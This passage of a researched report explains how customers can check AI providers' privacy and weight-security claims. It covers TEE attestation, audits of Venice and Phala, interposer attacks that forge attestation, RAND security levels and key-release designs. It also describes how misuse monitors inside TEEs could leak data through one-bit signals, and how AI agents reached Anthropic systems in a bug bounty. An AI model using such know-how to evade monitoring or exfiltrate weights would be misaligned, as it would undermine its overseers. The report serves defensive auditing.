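The researchers measured OpenPcc on one server with an H100 GPU, running Meta's small Llama-3 8B model. Getting a signed statement about both chips took about 2 seconds, and the client's checks took another 1.5 milliseconds. The server can reuse the statement until it expires, so attestation adds on average about 22 milliseconds per request if 100 requests share a statement, and less than 4 milliseconds if 1,000 do.

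*OpenPcc* also compares the full system against the same service with its hardware protections off, across 16 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests. With the protections on, the wait for the first word of an answer rose by a median of 6.7 per cent. The largest increase was 28.9 per cent, for a single short prompt, when there was little other work to hide the fixed overhead. After the first word, the model produced text a median of 3.8 per cent more slowly. Homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without ever decrypting it, would remove the need to trust the chip. But *OpenPcc* cites one such system that produces about 0.2 tokens per second, compared with 88 for OpenPcc with a single user.

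These figures suggest that speed is no longer a good reason to refuse attestation, at least for small models. They don't cover a finished private service, though. *OpenPcc* rates its design as fully meeting all seven criteria in its comparison, but its section on future work says that the reproducible build, the transparency log and the relay that hides users' network addresses don't exist yet. The prototype lets a client verify a server, but the public can't yet verify the software as planned.

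### Who offers attested answers today

Apple and Google use attested processing for some of their own features, and Meta uses it for AI features in WhatsApp. Trail of Bits audited Meta's system before launch and found flaws that Meta then fixed (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026)). None of these systems offers a general way to use a leading model with proof of what software the server is running.

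In documentation from May 2026, still the latest dated evidence on the main business services, Ansari found no attested answers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Amazon. Google rented out confidential machines at the time but did not offer this protection through its Gemini API. Ansari blamed the vendors' product decisions for the gap. The survey did not cover Microsoft's version of OpenAI's service, and any of these companies could have started offering attested answers since May, so customers would need to check the current documentation.

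Anthropic has worked on a design and OpenAI has long-term plans, but neither is a product that customers can test. Anthropic and the security company Irregular published a paper on protecting both prompts and model weights in TEEs, which *OpenPcc* describes as a high-level overview without a working implementation. OpenAI's plans include encrypting ChatGPT messages on users' devices so that even OpenAI can't read them, according to a statement quoted in *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*.

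On 16 September 2026, a smaller developer, Cohere, went further by letting customers who rent a dedicated copy of its models run them in confidential mode on both the processor and the GPU, at no extra charge (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). Kerner linked the launch to reports that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton had restricted their use of Anthropic's models after its retention change.

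Cohere told Kerner that every answer comes with an attestation report, but Kerner could not establish whether verification happens on each request or only when the machine starts. A customer should also ask when the report arrives, because a report that comes with the answer is too late to protect the prompt. In that case, the customer's software needs to check an earlier report before sending anything. Cohere registers the approved measurements with Intel, which can confirm that a machine matches them. A match doesn't show that the approved software keeps no logs, but Cohere plans to publish the code so that auditors can check this.

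Customers can also build their own attested service around a model whose weights they have. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) describes open-source tools from Google that check a server and encrypt prompts so that only the program inside it can read them. For one of its confidential products, Google lets customers use Intel's verification service, so they don't have to rely on Google to judge its own machines. Building a service this way isn't much help to someone who wants to use Claude or ChatGPT, because their developers don't release the weights.

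### Private processing and misuse monitoring

Attested privacy makes it harder for developers to catch misuse. If a service doesn't keep prompts and hides who sent them, its developer can't easily spot attacks spread over many requests. Such attacks led Anthropic to require 30-day retention. Google's design removes the user's identity and network address from the prompt's path, so the servers can't determine whether a hundred suspicious prompts came from one person.

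One answer is to put the safety checks inside the protected environment, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, suggests in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. The measured program would include a filter that refuses dangerous requests, so nobody would have to collect users' chats. This can work for a request that is dangerous by itself. To detect an attack spread over weeks, the program would also need a protected memory that links each user's requests, which would remove some of the anonymity that Apple and Google offer.

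Most monitoring schemes also need to send somebody a signal when they find something, and even a very small signal can leak information. A program that sends one bit after each request could be designed to pass on a 2,000-character text over 16,000 requests. Limiting the signal's size is therefore not enough, and outsiders also need to know what triggers it. But publishing the filter that triggers it would let attackers practise until they found prompts the filter missed. Publishing only the filter's hash would show that everyone faces the same filter without revealing what it reports.

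A reader of the same essay on the discussion site LessWrong objected that private monitoring is close to ordinary surveillance, and that governments would exploit this. Attestation offers some protection, because broadening a program's reporting rules changes its measurement. But if users have no other service, or their devices accept updates automatically, they will be able to see the change but not refuse it.

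### Recording what leaves the protected environment

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (November 2026) proposes recording every report that leaves the protected environment in a transparency log. Users could then see that disclosures had happened, even though they can't watch the server. The design assumes confidential virtual machines like those in OpenPcc. It counts an event as "committed" once its entry is in the log's append-only history.

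The program has to commit a log entry for each report before releasing it. If it released the report first, the operator could cut the power before the entry was recorded, leaving a disclosure with no entry. TEEs can't prevent this, because they don't guarantee that a machine keeps running. But logging first means that an operator who blocks the log also blocks the safety reports, so the service needs a rule for what to do when the log is down.

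The log also needs protection from whoever runs it. Data on disk lies outside the TEE, so the program has to encrypt it and check that nobody has altered it. An operator could still restore an older copy of the disk, which would pass these checks but lack the latest entries. Some systems, including Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework, address this by running the log's software inside TEEs. That software keeps track of the latest state, and runs on several machines so that it can survive failures.

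A log can keep every entry accurately and still be incomplete if the program can send data without logging it. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* points out that the surrounding system has to ensure that every relevant event reaches the log that users inspect. A checker would look in the measured code for every route out of the virtual machine, including error messages and usage statistics, and confirm that each one either carries no user data or goes through the log. The log could then support a claim such as "Anthropic received 12 safety reports about this account in November", but it would not show whether those reports were justified.

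The table lists common claims about attested services and what attestation contributes to each.

| Claim | Can attestation support it? | What else the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| The server loaded this code | Yes | Trust in the chip maker, and a published measurement to compare |
| The server has this configuration, such as debugging turned off | Yes, if the signed report covers the setting | A client that rejects the wrong value |
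| This key belongs to the attested program | Yes, if the signed report covers the key | Code that never gives the private key away |
| The server loaded these weights | Only if the measured code checks their hash | The expected hash, from someone who tested that model |
| Every user gets the same software | Not by itself | A public log, and devices that refuse unlisted versions |
| The code doesn't keep prompts | Not by itself | Someone who has read the code and can match it to the measurement |
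| The code has no security flaws | No | Continuing inspection, which can find flaws but not rule them out |
| The server is in a particular country | No | A contract, an inspection or other evidence of location |
| Nobody made a copy elsewhere | No | Checks on every other place the data went, including the user's device and outside services |

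## Checking a service that claims attested privacy

Several smaller companies already sell attested access to models whose weights are public. One of them, Venice, passes customers' prompts to machines run by other companies, including Phala and NEAR AI. Phala advertises that under its partnership with Venice the provider has "zero access to user data or outputs". NEAR AI (2026) similarly claims that nobody, not even the infrastructure provider, can see the data handled by the models it hosts for Venice. Customers can test much of this themselves because these services provide their attestation reports.

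### The checks, in order

The order matters because later checks rely on earlier ones. For example, a report with a false signature is no evidence of how a server handles its logs. "The operator" below means whoever runs the servers.

1. Send a new random number and confirm that the signed report contains it, which rules out an old report.
2. Trace the hardware signature to the chip maker's root certificate, and confirm that the processor has its latest security updates.
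3. Confirm that the signed report covers the public key that will encrypt the prompt.
4. Verify the GPU's own evidence, including its signature, and look for something that ties that GPU to this server.
5. Find out whether the server started from a production or a development system image. Development images often include debugging tools and remote login.
6. List the settings that the operator can change without changing the measurement, and check that none of them affects what happens to a prompt.
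7. Look for any way to log in to the server remotely, including a login key that the operator could add at startup.
8. Read the logging settings, especially for failed requests, because error messages often contain part of the request.
9. Check whether the report covers a hash of the model's weights.
10. Find out which other machines handle the prompt as readable text, and repeat the checks for each of them.
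11. Confirm that the software refuses to send the prompt if a check fails.

A program can check the random number, signatures and keys, but someone usually has to read the measured configuration and source code to find login keys or logs. *Teep* (2026) is an open-source program that runs on the customer's computer and automates up to 29 checks. It has 13 more for services with an attested gateway, a machine that receives prompts and passes them on. The checks add 200 to 500 milliseconds to the first request, and Teep then reuses the result for ten minutes.

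Teep blocks a request if an "enforced" check fails, but a request that goes through may still have failed several other checks. Teep's documentation describes some failures as known limitations. A customer should therefore look at the full list of results and at which checks Teep enforces for their provider.

Checking the key has a weakness that customers can't easily test for. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which adds attestation to the encryption that protects ordinary web connections. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented an attack in which the customer's device verifies an honest server but encrypts its data to a malicious one. The flaw affected Meta's system for WhatsApp and Contrast,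 a product from Edgeless Systems. A customer should ask which method a provider uses and what stops an attacker from diverting the connection.

Trail of Bits concluded from its WhatsApp audit that any input the hardware doesn't measure, and any missing check, can become a vulnerability. An audit of Venice in August 2026 found both unmeasured inputs and missing checks.

### Juraj Bednar's audit of Venice

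Venice offers two kinds of protected model. According to Venice's documentation, a request to a model with only TEE protection still reaches Venice as readable text. Venice is unable to read the requests it relays only when the customer uses end-to-end encryption (E2EE).

The programmer Juraj Bednar (2026) audited the encrypted route and posted a ranked list of findings on 6 August. Bednar maintains a free program that encrypts prompts for Venice on the user's computer, and used the AI model Claude Opus 5 to help verify the results. (Another program with the same name used an older library that skipped proper verification, so users should check which one they install.)

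The user's computer checks the attestation report from a gateway that Phala operates, then encrypts the prompt with the key in that report. The gateway decrypts the prompt and sends it to a router, which forwards it to a GPU machine that runs the model. The user doesn't contact the router, but the gateway's measured code includes a program that checks the router's report. The gateway then signs a receipt containing a hash of that report. Bednar downloaded the router's report and verified it against Intel's certificates, so the evidence was valid up to the router.

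The table lists the gaps that Bednar found, from the post and from a later article, *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*.

| Finding | Privacy claim it weakens |
|---|---|
| The gateway's startup script can install a login key with full control, and attestation doesn't reveal whether anyone installed one | Phala can't read prompts |
| Nobody has measured the software on the GPU machine | No machine on the route logs prompts |
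| The gateway's settings allow public logs and detailed error logs | The gateway never exposes any text (parts of failed requests could leak) |
| If the router fails its check, the gateway records the failure and sends the prompt anyway | Prompts go only to verified machines |
| The gateway runs a development image that isn't public | Outsiders can inspect the whole system |
| The gateway compiles its program at startup, using stored files that the hardware doesn't measure | The running program matches the published code |
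| The gateway doesn't publish the random number it sent to the router | The router's report is current |
| The evidence doesn't cover the model's weights | The customer gets the model they chose, which is about correctness more than privacy |

Bednar considers the possible login key and the unmeasured GPU software the most serious problems for confidentiality. Anyone with a login key could read every prompt that passes through the gateway. The audit's evidence can't rule out that Phala installed a key or that the GPU machine keeps logs, but it doesn't show that either is true.

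The unenforced check matters more than Bednar's ranking suggests. Users rely on the gateway to check the router, but this protects a prompt only if the gateway won't send it to a router that fails. Without enforcement, users can learn of a failure from the receipt, but only after the gateway has sent the prompt. The gateway's software can enforce the check, but Venice's API rejected the option to turn enforcement on.

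Bednar argues that a swapped model would give worse answers but wouldn't leak what the user typed, which is true if the model only writes text. A tampered model that could call outside tools might send the prompt elsewhere, though this is probably a small risk on Venice's encrypted route, where tools barely work.

Bednar concludes that Venice can't read the encrypted prompts but Phala could, either through a login key or through logging on the GPU machine. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that Venice relays only encrypted text, but not Phala's claim of "zero access". The findings don't cover NEAR AI's claim, which concerns different machines. Bednar writes that ruling out login keys and enforcing the failed check would make the system "genuinely hard to break". That seems generous, because the software on the GPU machine would still be unmeasured.

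### A dashboard that tests providers every day

Andrew Miller runs *Is private inference real yet?*, a public dashboard that requests attestation evidence from private AI services every day and publishes the results and its code. Bednar says it covered about twenty providers by August. A copy from 13 May 2026 lists 22 entries from four providers: NEAR AI, Tinfoil, Venice and RedPill, which is Phala's gateway to several hosts.

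Seven columns show whether:

- the report contains the dashboard's random number
- the main processor's evidence is valid
- the report covers the encryption key
- the GPU has supplied evidence
- the key matches the service's stated address
- the report commits to a particular configuration file
- the machine behind the gateway passes its own check

Another column is green only if the service passes every check that its design requires, and the last column gives the response time.

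In May, only one of the 22 entries, GLM-5 through Venice, was green overall, and even it had a cross for the check on the machine behind the gateway. Four NEAR AI models had the same ticks and cross but were not green overall. The dashboard probably doesn't require that check for Venice's design, so the overall column is a poor way to compare the two companies.

Of the 21 other entries, ten had some valid evidence, and eleven had none. Most of the empty rows say little about security:

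- Four were connection failures, including two Venice models that took more than 60 seconds to respond.
- Two were for models that NEAR AI's service did not recognise.
- One was a Venice model for which the service replied that no attestation was available.
- Four were Tinfoil entries with no explanation.

A tick on the dashboard could also be misleading, because the dashboard used a Phala tool that read statements from NVIDIA's and Intel's verification services without checking their signatures. A tick for the GPU therefore didn't prove that NVIDIA had issued the statement.

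Reviewers also assign each provider to Stage 0 or Stage 1, depending on things the daily test can't check, such as whether the service has back doors and whether customers can see software changes. The ratings assume that the customer uses a strict client, which is software that checks the whole route and stops if anything is wrong. NEAR AI reached Stage 1 when used with one such client, hermes-agent. All six of Tinfoil's entries in the daily test were empty, but it also reached Stage 1 because an audit had found that none of the settings its operator controls could affect a prompt's path.

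RedPill was at Stage 0. On 5 May all its Phala models were starting from development images that let the operator log in, and no check by the customer could fix that. Phala had a production image without remote login but had not switched to it. Bednar found the same kind of development image on Venice's gateway three months later, which suggests a recurring practice at Phala more than an isolated mistake. Venice's infrastructure was rated Stage 0 to 1, depending on which company ran the model. Venice's published instructions for AI agents got Stage 0 because they left out the standard verification steps.

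### The model substitution of 5 May 2026

The hermes-agent client also caught NEAR AI's service substituting one model for another. On 5 May 2026, the service silently sent a request for DeepSeek-V3.1 to Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model from a different developer. The client detected this by comparing the answering model's name with the name in the request.

NEAR AI may simply have retired the older model and redirected its traffic. Even so, a customer who had tested DeepSeek for accuracy or safety would have been relying on results for the wrong model. Comparing model names also doesn't detect a server that runs different weights under the right name. Detecting that requires an attested hash of the weights or statistical tests of the answers.

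### What the providers have changed

NEAR AI changed its gateway in March and April 2026 to verify each machine behind it before using it. In May the gateway still had no list of approved configurations, so any genuine, up-to-date Intel machine could pass, whatever software it ran. The hermes-agent client closed this gap for its users by accepting only configurations on its own list.

Phala has also tightened the security of dstack, the open-source framework that Venice's gateway uses. In a security update, Phala says that it fixed every finding it accepted and now requires some checks that customers previously had to configure. It told dstack users to install version 0.5.6, but RedPill was already running version 0.5.8 on some machines by 5 May, so the update doesn't address Bednar's August findings.

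Phala's *Private Inference* now advertises a signed receipt with every response. It also says that when Phala hosts the model, the encrypted connection ends inside an attested machine that runs it. If this applies to Venice's route, it would address part of the problem with the GPU machine. A customer could check by looking for that machine's own report and reading which software it covers, but would still need to ask about login keys and logs.

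According to Phala's *dstack Security Audit*, an independent firm, zkSecurity, examined the framework's tools and the recipes for its production images in May and June 2025. The review is useful evidence about dstack, but it doesn't cover the settings on Venice's gateway, which was using a development image in August 2026.

### Attacks by someone who can open the server

All these checks assume that the hardware signs only true reports. Researchers have repeatedly broken this assumption by placing a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a server's processor and its memory. The table shows what four of these attacks needed and what they did to attestation.

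| Attack | Cost of equipment | Access needed | Consequence for attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (September 2025) | Under $1,000 | Physical access for under 45 minutes | Stole an Intel signing key, which allows forged reports |
| Battering RAM (September 2025) | Under €50 | Limited access to the motherboard | Falsified attestation on AMD servers |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Under $1,000 | Brief physical access and control of the operating system | Forged Intel reports and reused NVIDIA evidence from another computer |
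| DDRop (September 2026) | $159 in parts | One brief visit and control of the server's software | Made a tampered virtual machine report an approved measurement |

SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* gives the cost of WireTap, and KU Leuven, where some of Battering RAM's developers work, gives the cost of Battering RAM. Keysight (2025) describes what both attacks mean for attestation. Both worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, TEE.fail extended the threat to the newer DDR5 memory and so to the latest confidential virtual machines.

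In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues took a signing key from an Intel machine that had Intel's best security status, "UpToDate". The key let them sign any report they liked. They tried this on applications built with dstack, including the front end of a language-model service, and passed NVIDIA's attestation while running the work with no TEE protection. A customer of such a service would have received a valid signature, a fresh random number and an approved measurement, but none of these would have been evidence that a TEE was protecting their data.

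*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that the attack takes three minutes, while the forum article *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* gives about fifteen. Either would fit into a maintenance visit. The Hacker News (2025) reported that when the researchers published TEE.fail, there was no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack.

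Earlier attacks on DDR5 memory could only read data. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes DDRop as the first attack to alter what an up-to-date Intel confidential virtual machine holds in memory. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) explains that the processor can confirm that its memory is encrypted but not that the contents are current. Intel's optional stronger protection mode makes it harder to tamper with another customer's virtual machine. But an operator could still launch its own tampered machine and give it an approved measurement, which is what a dishonest AI provider would want to do.

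Some recent attacks don't require anyone to touch the server. *Mior* (2026) showed that an operator could use software alone to forge valid attestation reports on AMD servers. *SKYFALL*, another attack on AMD processors, lets an operator's software recover data from protected virtual machines. Chip makers can often fix software attacks with updates, so a customer's software should reject a processor that lacks them.

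### The chip makers' replies

Intel and AMD don't claim to stop attacks with an interposer. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change its position that these physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also calls them out of scope and says AMD does not plan mitigations. Schneier objects that physical access is exactly the threat this technology is supposed to protect against.

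The disagreement comes partly from how companies use the chips. Intel and AMD designed the server versions for data centres where customers trust the operator to protect the machines, but many services use them to promise that customers don't have to trust the operator. A customer should therefore compare a service's privacy claim with the chip maker's description of what the chip protects against.

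Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update can repair the memory encryption in its current processors. After Battering RAM, SecurityWeek reported that Intel had pointed to an extra memory-encryption feature in some processors and urged customers to protect their machines physically. In November 2026 AMD announced chips that resist physical tampering, but according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, they belong to AMD's Versal line, which is separate from the server processors that confidential cloud services use.

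The other response has been to establish where a server is and who controls it, which an ordinary attestation report doesn't show. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* gives the example of Google Cloud, which publishes the startup software for its Intel confidential machines. Someone who ran that software in a basement would get a report that looked the same as one from Google's data centre. Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds do add a signature showing that the machine is theirs. Intel has designed a standard way for any hosting company to do this, but the tools were not yet available when the article appeared. A project called Proof of Cloud sends people to confirm which company holds a particular machine, but this has to be done for each processor, so it doesn't scale well.

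### Who has physical access

The operator, usually the party whose promise the customer wants to check, often has physical access to the hardware. De Meulemeester and colleagues also list technicians and contractors, people who handle equipment during delivery, and governments that can compel access. Guards and fingerprint readers at a data centre keep strangers out, but they don't protect the customer from the operator, who controls them.

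A signed statement of who holds the machine is therefore most useful when the AI provider rents its servers from another company. If a small provider runs its service in Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft's signature is evidence that the provider's staff can't open the server, though the customer has to trust Microsoft to keep them out. If the provider owns the data centre, it signs the statement itself, so the signature gives customers no further reason to trust it.

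Attestation still makes cheating harder. KU Leuven says Battering RAM can work without leaving a trace, but *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that installing an interposer in a large data centre would involve several people, any of whom might reveal it. On an ordinary server, an employee with the right password can read prompts from a desk. The same article quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google, as saying that it is meant to make forced disclosure of customer data too expensive, and that eliminating all need to trust the host is a bad goal.

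A customer can ask the provider which company owns the building, who can open the server, whether those people work for the AI company, and which country's authorities could order them to help. If the AI company owns the building and employs everyone who can open the server, a valid attestation report is good evidence that the service isn't carelessly logging data or exposing it to curious employees, but weak evidence that the company isn't deliberately cheating.

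## Checking how well model weights are protected

A developer has strong reasons of its own to protect its model weights, because a thief who copied them would have its most valuable product. Someone relying on its promise to protect them therefore has more reason to worry that its defences are weaker than it believes, or that it has decided not to pay for better ones, than that it is secretly breaking the promise.

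This is also the hardest promise to check in public, because a full description of the defences would help a thief. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* page includes an October 2024 plan to detect intruders with decoys such as fake model weights. Anthropic can say that it uses decoys, but if it published which files were fake, a thief would avoid them. Network diagrams and alarm rules are similarly sensitive. Outsiders can't count on hearing about a theft either, because the thief may use the copy in secret.

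An outside checker can reasonably expect a developer to publish other facts that are much less useful to a thief, such as which kinds of attacker and which employees the defences are meant to stop, and who has tested the defences.

### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for rating the security of model weights has five levels (SL1 to SL5). It comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, most of them at the US research organisation RAND. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, according to a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

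| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the world's most capable states |

SL5, the top level, is far more demanding than SL4. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first version of detailed requirements for SL5, describes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything publicly known.

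Developers generally haven't published which of RAND's security levels they have reached, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI about protecting data centres and weights. So a checker has to compare the attackers RAND describes with those a developer names in its own documents.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic's policy requires stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. One set of safeguards, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), includes a security standard for protecting weights from theft. Under version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, this standard should stop attackers including organised cybercrime groups, corporate espionage teams and employees, but it covers state hackers only if they use broad, untargeted techniques. For attackers outside the company, the standard is roughly equivalent to RAND's SL3. Anthropic did not claim that ASL-3 would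 stop the targeted state operations covered by SL4.

The standard falls short of SL3 in protecting against insiders. Before version 2.2, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee secretly working for a foreign government. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Sophisticated insiders include any employee with access to systems that process model weights, even for a limited time and regardless of skill.

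Suppose an engineer with temporary access to such a system decides, without any government's involvement, to sell the weights to a competitor. Only the new wording excluded this engineer from the standard. Anthropic could still have controls against such a theft, but it could meet ASL-3 even if they were too weak to stop it.

Eight days after the change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it deployed under ASL-3. The company wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it expected models in the near future to need these protections. It added in its announcement that the policy allowed it to use a higher standard than it was sure a model needed, and that doing so early gave it time to test and refine the safeguards.

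That explains why Anthropic adopted ASL-3 when it did, but not why it narrowed the standard first. Anthropic disclosed the revision in a marked-up copy of the policy and described it as "minor". But employees who can reach the weights are among the people best placed to steal them, and outsiders don't know how many there are. "Minor" might be fair if a dozen people had such access, but if most of the research staff had it, the standard left out much of the insider threat. The timing suggests that Anthropic could not yet meet the earlier wording, although it may have noticed, while preparing to apply the standard, that the footnote committed it to more than it had intended.

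Anthropic has since rewritten the whole policy. Version 3.0, from February 2026, introduced a published roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of Anthropic's models. By 26 May, the policy had reached version 3.3. Anyone assessing Anthropic's current commitment should read the latest version and roadmap, and check which insiders they cover.

### What OpenAI and Google have disclosed

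The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended security levels on RAND's scale, from SL2 for models that could seriously help with cyberattacks to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. These recommendations don't show how well Google protects Gemini today. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses the company's own risk categories, so a checker has to work out which attackers OpenAI has in mind. The checker needs the current version of both frameworks.

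One study compares the companies on the same questions. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to protect unreleased weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Three of them covered weight security:

- storing and working with the weights in a suitably secure environment
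- running a programme to detect insider threats
- limiting access to staff whose jobs require it

A company scored a point if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 gave enough evidence that it met the indicator. The researchers did not count leaks or press reports. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6 per cent. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

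Weight security had the lowest average score of the eight commitments. The table shows every company with at least one point.

| Company | Secure environment | Insider programme | Limited access | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | 67% |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| Google | No | No | Yes | 33% |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | 33% |
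| Palantir | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% in the tables, 0% in the text |

The disagreement about Palantir's score affects the headline result, which is an average of 17 per cent in the abstract and 23 per cent in the results section. The first figure is right if Palantir scored zero, and the second if it scored 100 per cent. The 100 per cent is probably the mistake, because the text also states that no company got full marks and that only Anthropic documented an insider programme.

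A company can protect its weights well without telling anyone, so a score of zero isn't evidence of poor security. Some of the companies also hardly develop models, so they may have few weights to protect. Wang and colleagues accept that the companies had not promised to publish this information and that too much disclosure could weaken security. They reply that at least one company met each indicator, so the others could probably reveal more without harm, which is a good argument for more disclosure.

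Anthropic's "No" for limited access shows how much the scores depend on documentation. In October 2024, Anthropic had published a list of planned ASL-3 controls that included tight limits on access to weights, and noted that many of the controls were already in place. It also called the plans non-binding, which may be why Anthropic received no point for them.

A "Yes" also has limits, because it shows only that a company described a measure, not that the measure works. The scores also don't place OpenAI or Google on RAND's scale, because an access rule that stops a curious employee may do nothing against a foreign intelligence service.

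### Questions to ask a developer

A checker can learn more by asking about particular defences. The developer will have to show some of the evidence privately to an auditor or government body, which can then publish its conclusion and a description of what it examined.

| Question | Evidence worth accepting | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Who can reach the weights? | Access records that an auditor has compared with the approvals, and the number of people who could get access | Administrators who can change the rules or the records |
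| How many copies exist? | A full list of copies, including backups and partners' clouds, plus an auditor's own search for others | Copies on devices outside the search |
| Are the weights encrypted while in use? | Attestation reports from the machines that run the model, and the rules for releasing the key | Readable copies elsewhere |
| How does the developer limit outgoing traffic? | A test in which someone tries to send out a dummy file as large as the model | Somebody carrying out a disk |
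| Which insiders are in scope? | The written definition, and the number of staff it excludes | Outsiders who steal an employee's login |
| Who tested this? | The tester's name, the dates, what the tester could attack, and the main results | Systems the tester had to leave alone |

For the first question, Anthropic's 2024 plan is a useful example. Under the plan, staff would get only temporary access to the weights, with the fewest permissions they needed. Each request would need a written reason, a colleague's approval and a physical security key. An auditor could pick 20 occasions when someone opened the weights and check whether each was approved. The plan also included tools that would let staff do research without direct access to the weights, which would reduce the number of requests.

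The number of copies matters because a thief will look for the least protected one. Strong protection at a data centre is little help if a readable copy of the weights is on a laptop. According to *Security*, AI researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own hardware and laptops, though the speaker expected developers to increasingly confine weights to data centres.

Limits on outgoing traffic work because model weights are very large. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) puts today's largest models at between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters. A trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up a terabyte. A thief could copy that much data in about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but would need more than nine days at 10 megabits per second, which gives the developer time to notice. The limit has to apply to all machines together,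 because a thief who controlled 100 machines, each allowed 10 megabits per second, could finish in just over two hours.

The value of a security test depends on what it covered as well as who ran it. Anthropic's plan included hiring outside experts to simulate attacks by insiders and through compromised suppliers, which would reveal more about the risk of weight theft than a test of the company's public website. Scope matters in the same way for security certificates and for reviews by independent evaluators such as METR.

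### Releasing the key only to an attested machine

Encrypting weights on a disk is simple, but a model can't run on encrypted weights, so some machine must have the key. Pattern Labs, which has since renamed itself Irregular, worked with Anthropic on a design that gives the key only to a machine running approved software:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts the encrypted files in ordinary cloud storage. A separate key service holds the key.
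2. A server starts a loading program inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) and copies in the encrypted weights.
3. The program creates a temporary pair of keys and sends the key service an attestation report containing the public one.
4. The key service checks the report's signature and compares the measurement with its list of approved programs. If both are right, it encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it back.
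5. The program recovers the key, decrypts the weights inside the TEE and runs the model.

A cloud company employee who copied the storage disk would get only encrypted files. The loading program contains no secrets, so the developer can let others read its code and confirm that it doesn't send the weights anywhere.

Security then depends largely on who controls the key service. The cloud company's own service is the most convenient choice, but an attacker who took over the developer's administrator account could edit the access rules and request the key from outside a TEE. The cloud company could also bypass the rules. A developer can avoid both problems by running the service on its own machines, but building it securely and checking attestation reports correctly is difficult. The developer can also put the service inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves. According to Pattern Labs and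 Anthropic, RAND's recommendations for SL4 and SL5 effectively require this.

Even a well-placed key leaves other ways to get the weights:

- **Old software.** If the developer retires a loading program because of a security flaw but leaves it on the approved list, an attacker can start that version, get the key and exploit the flaw.
- **A tampered build.** An attacker who controls the computers that build the program can add code to leak the weights before anyone measures it. The developer may then approve the bad version.
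- **Readable copies.** If training happens outside a TEE, readable weights exist before the developer encrypts them. They may also survive in backups.
- **Later decryption.** A thief can keep the encrypted files until someone steals the key or breaks the encryption.

RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 also include a TEE that resists physical attacks. Since Intel and AMD don't claim to stop interposer attacks, their server chips don't seem to meet this requirement by themselves.

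An auditor can test parts of such a system. The auditor could alter one line of the loading program, start it, and confirm that the key service does not release the key, then run the same check on each retired version of the program. The auditor should also ask who can edit the access rules, and compare the log of released keys with the list of servers that were supposed to be running the model. *Confidential Inference Systems* describes a design, so it isn't evidence that Anthropic protects Claude this way.

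### The Cathedral intrusion

On 26 October 2026 Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral was taking part in Anthropic's programme to reward outsiders for finding security flaws. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through third-party software for sales, human resources, IT and administration. According to Cathedral's draft report, they reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

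Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral's researchers had reached a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems, and data including business contact details and some basic user account records. It said they had not reached users' conversations, source code or model weights. According to Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, Anthropic said Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into its software directly.

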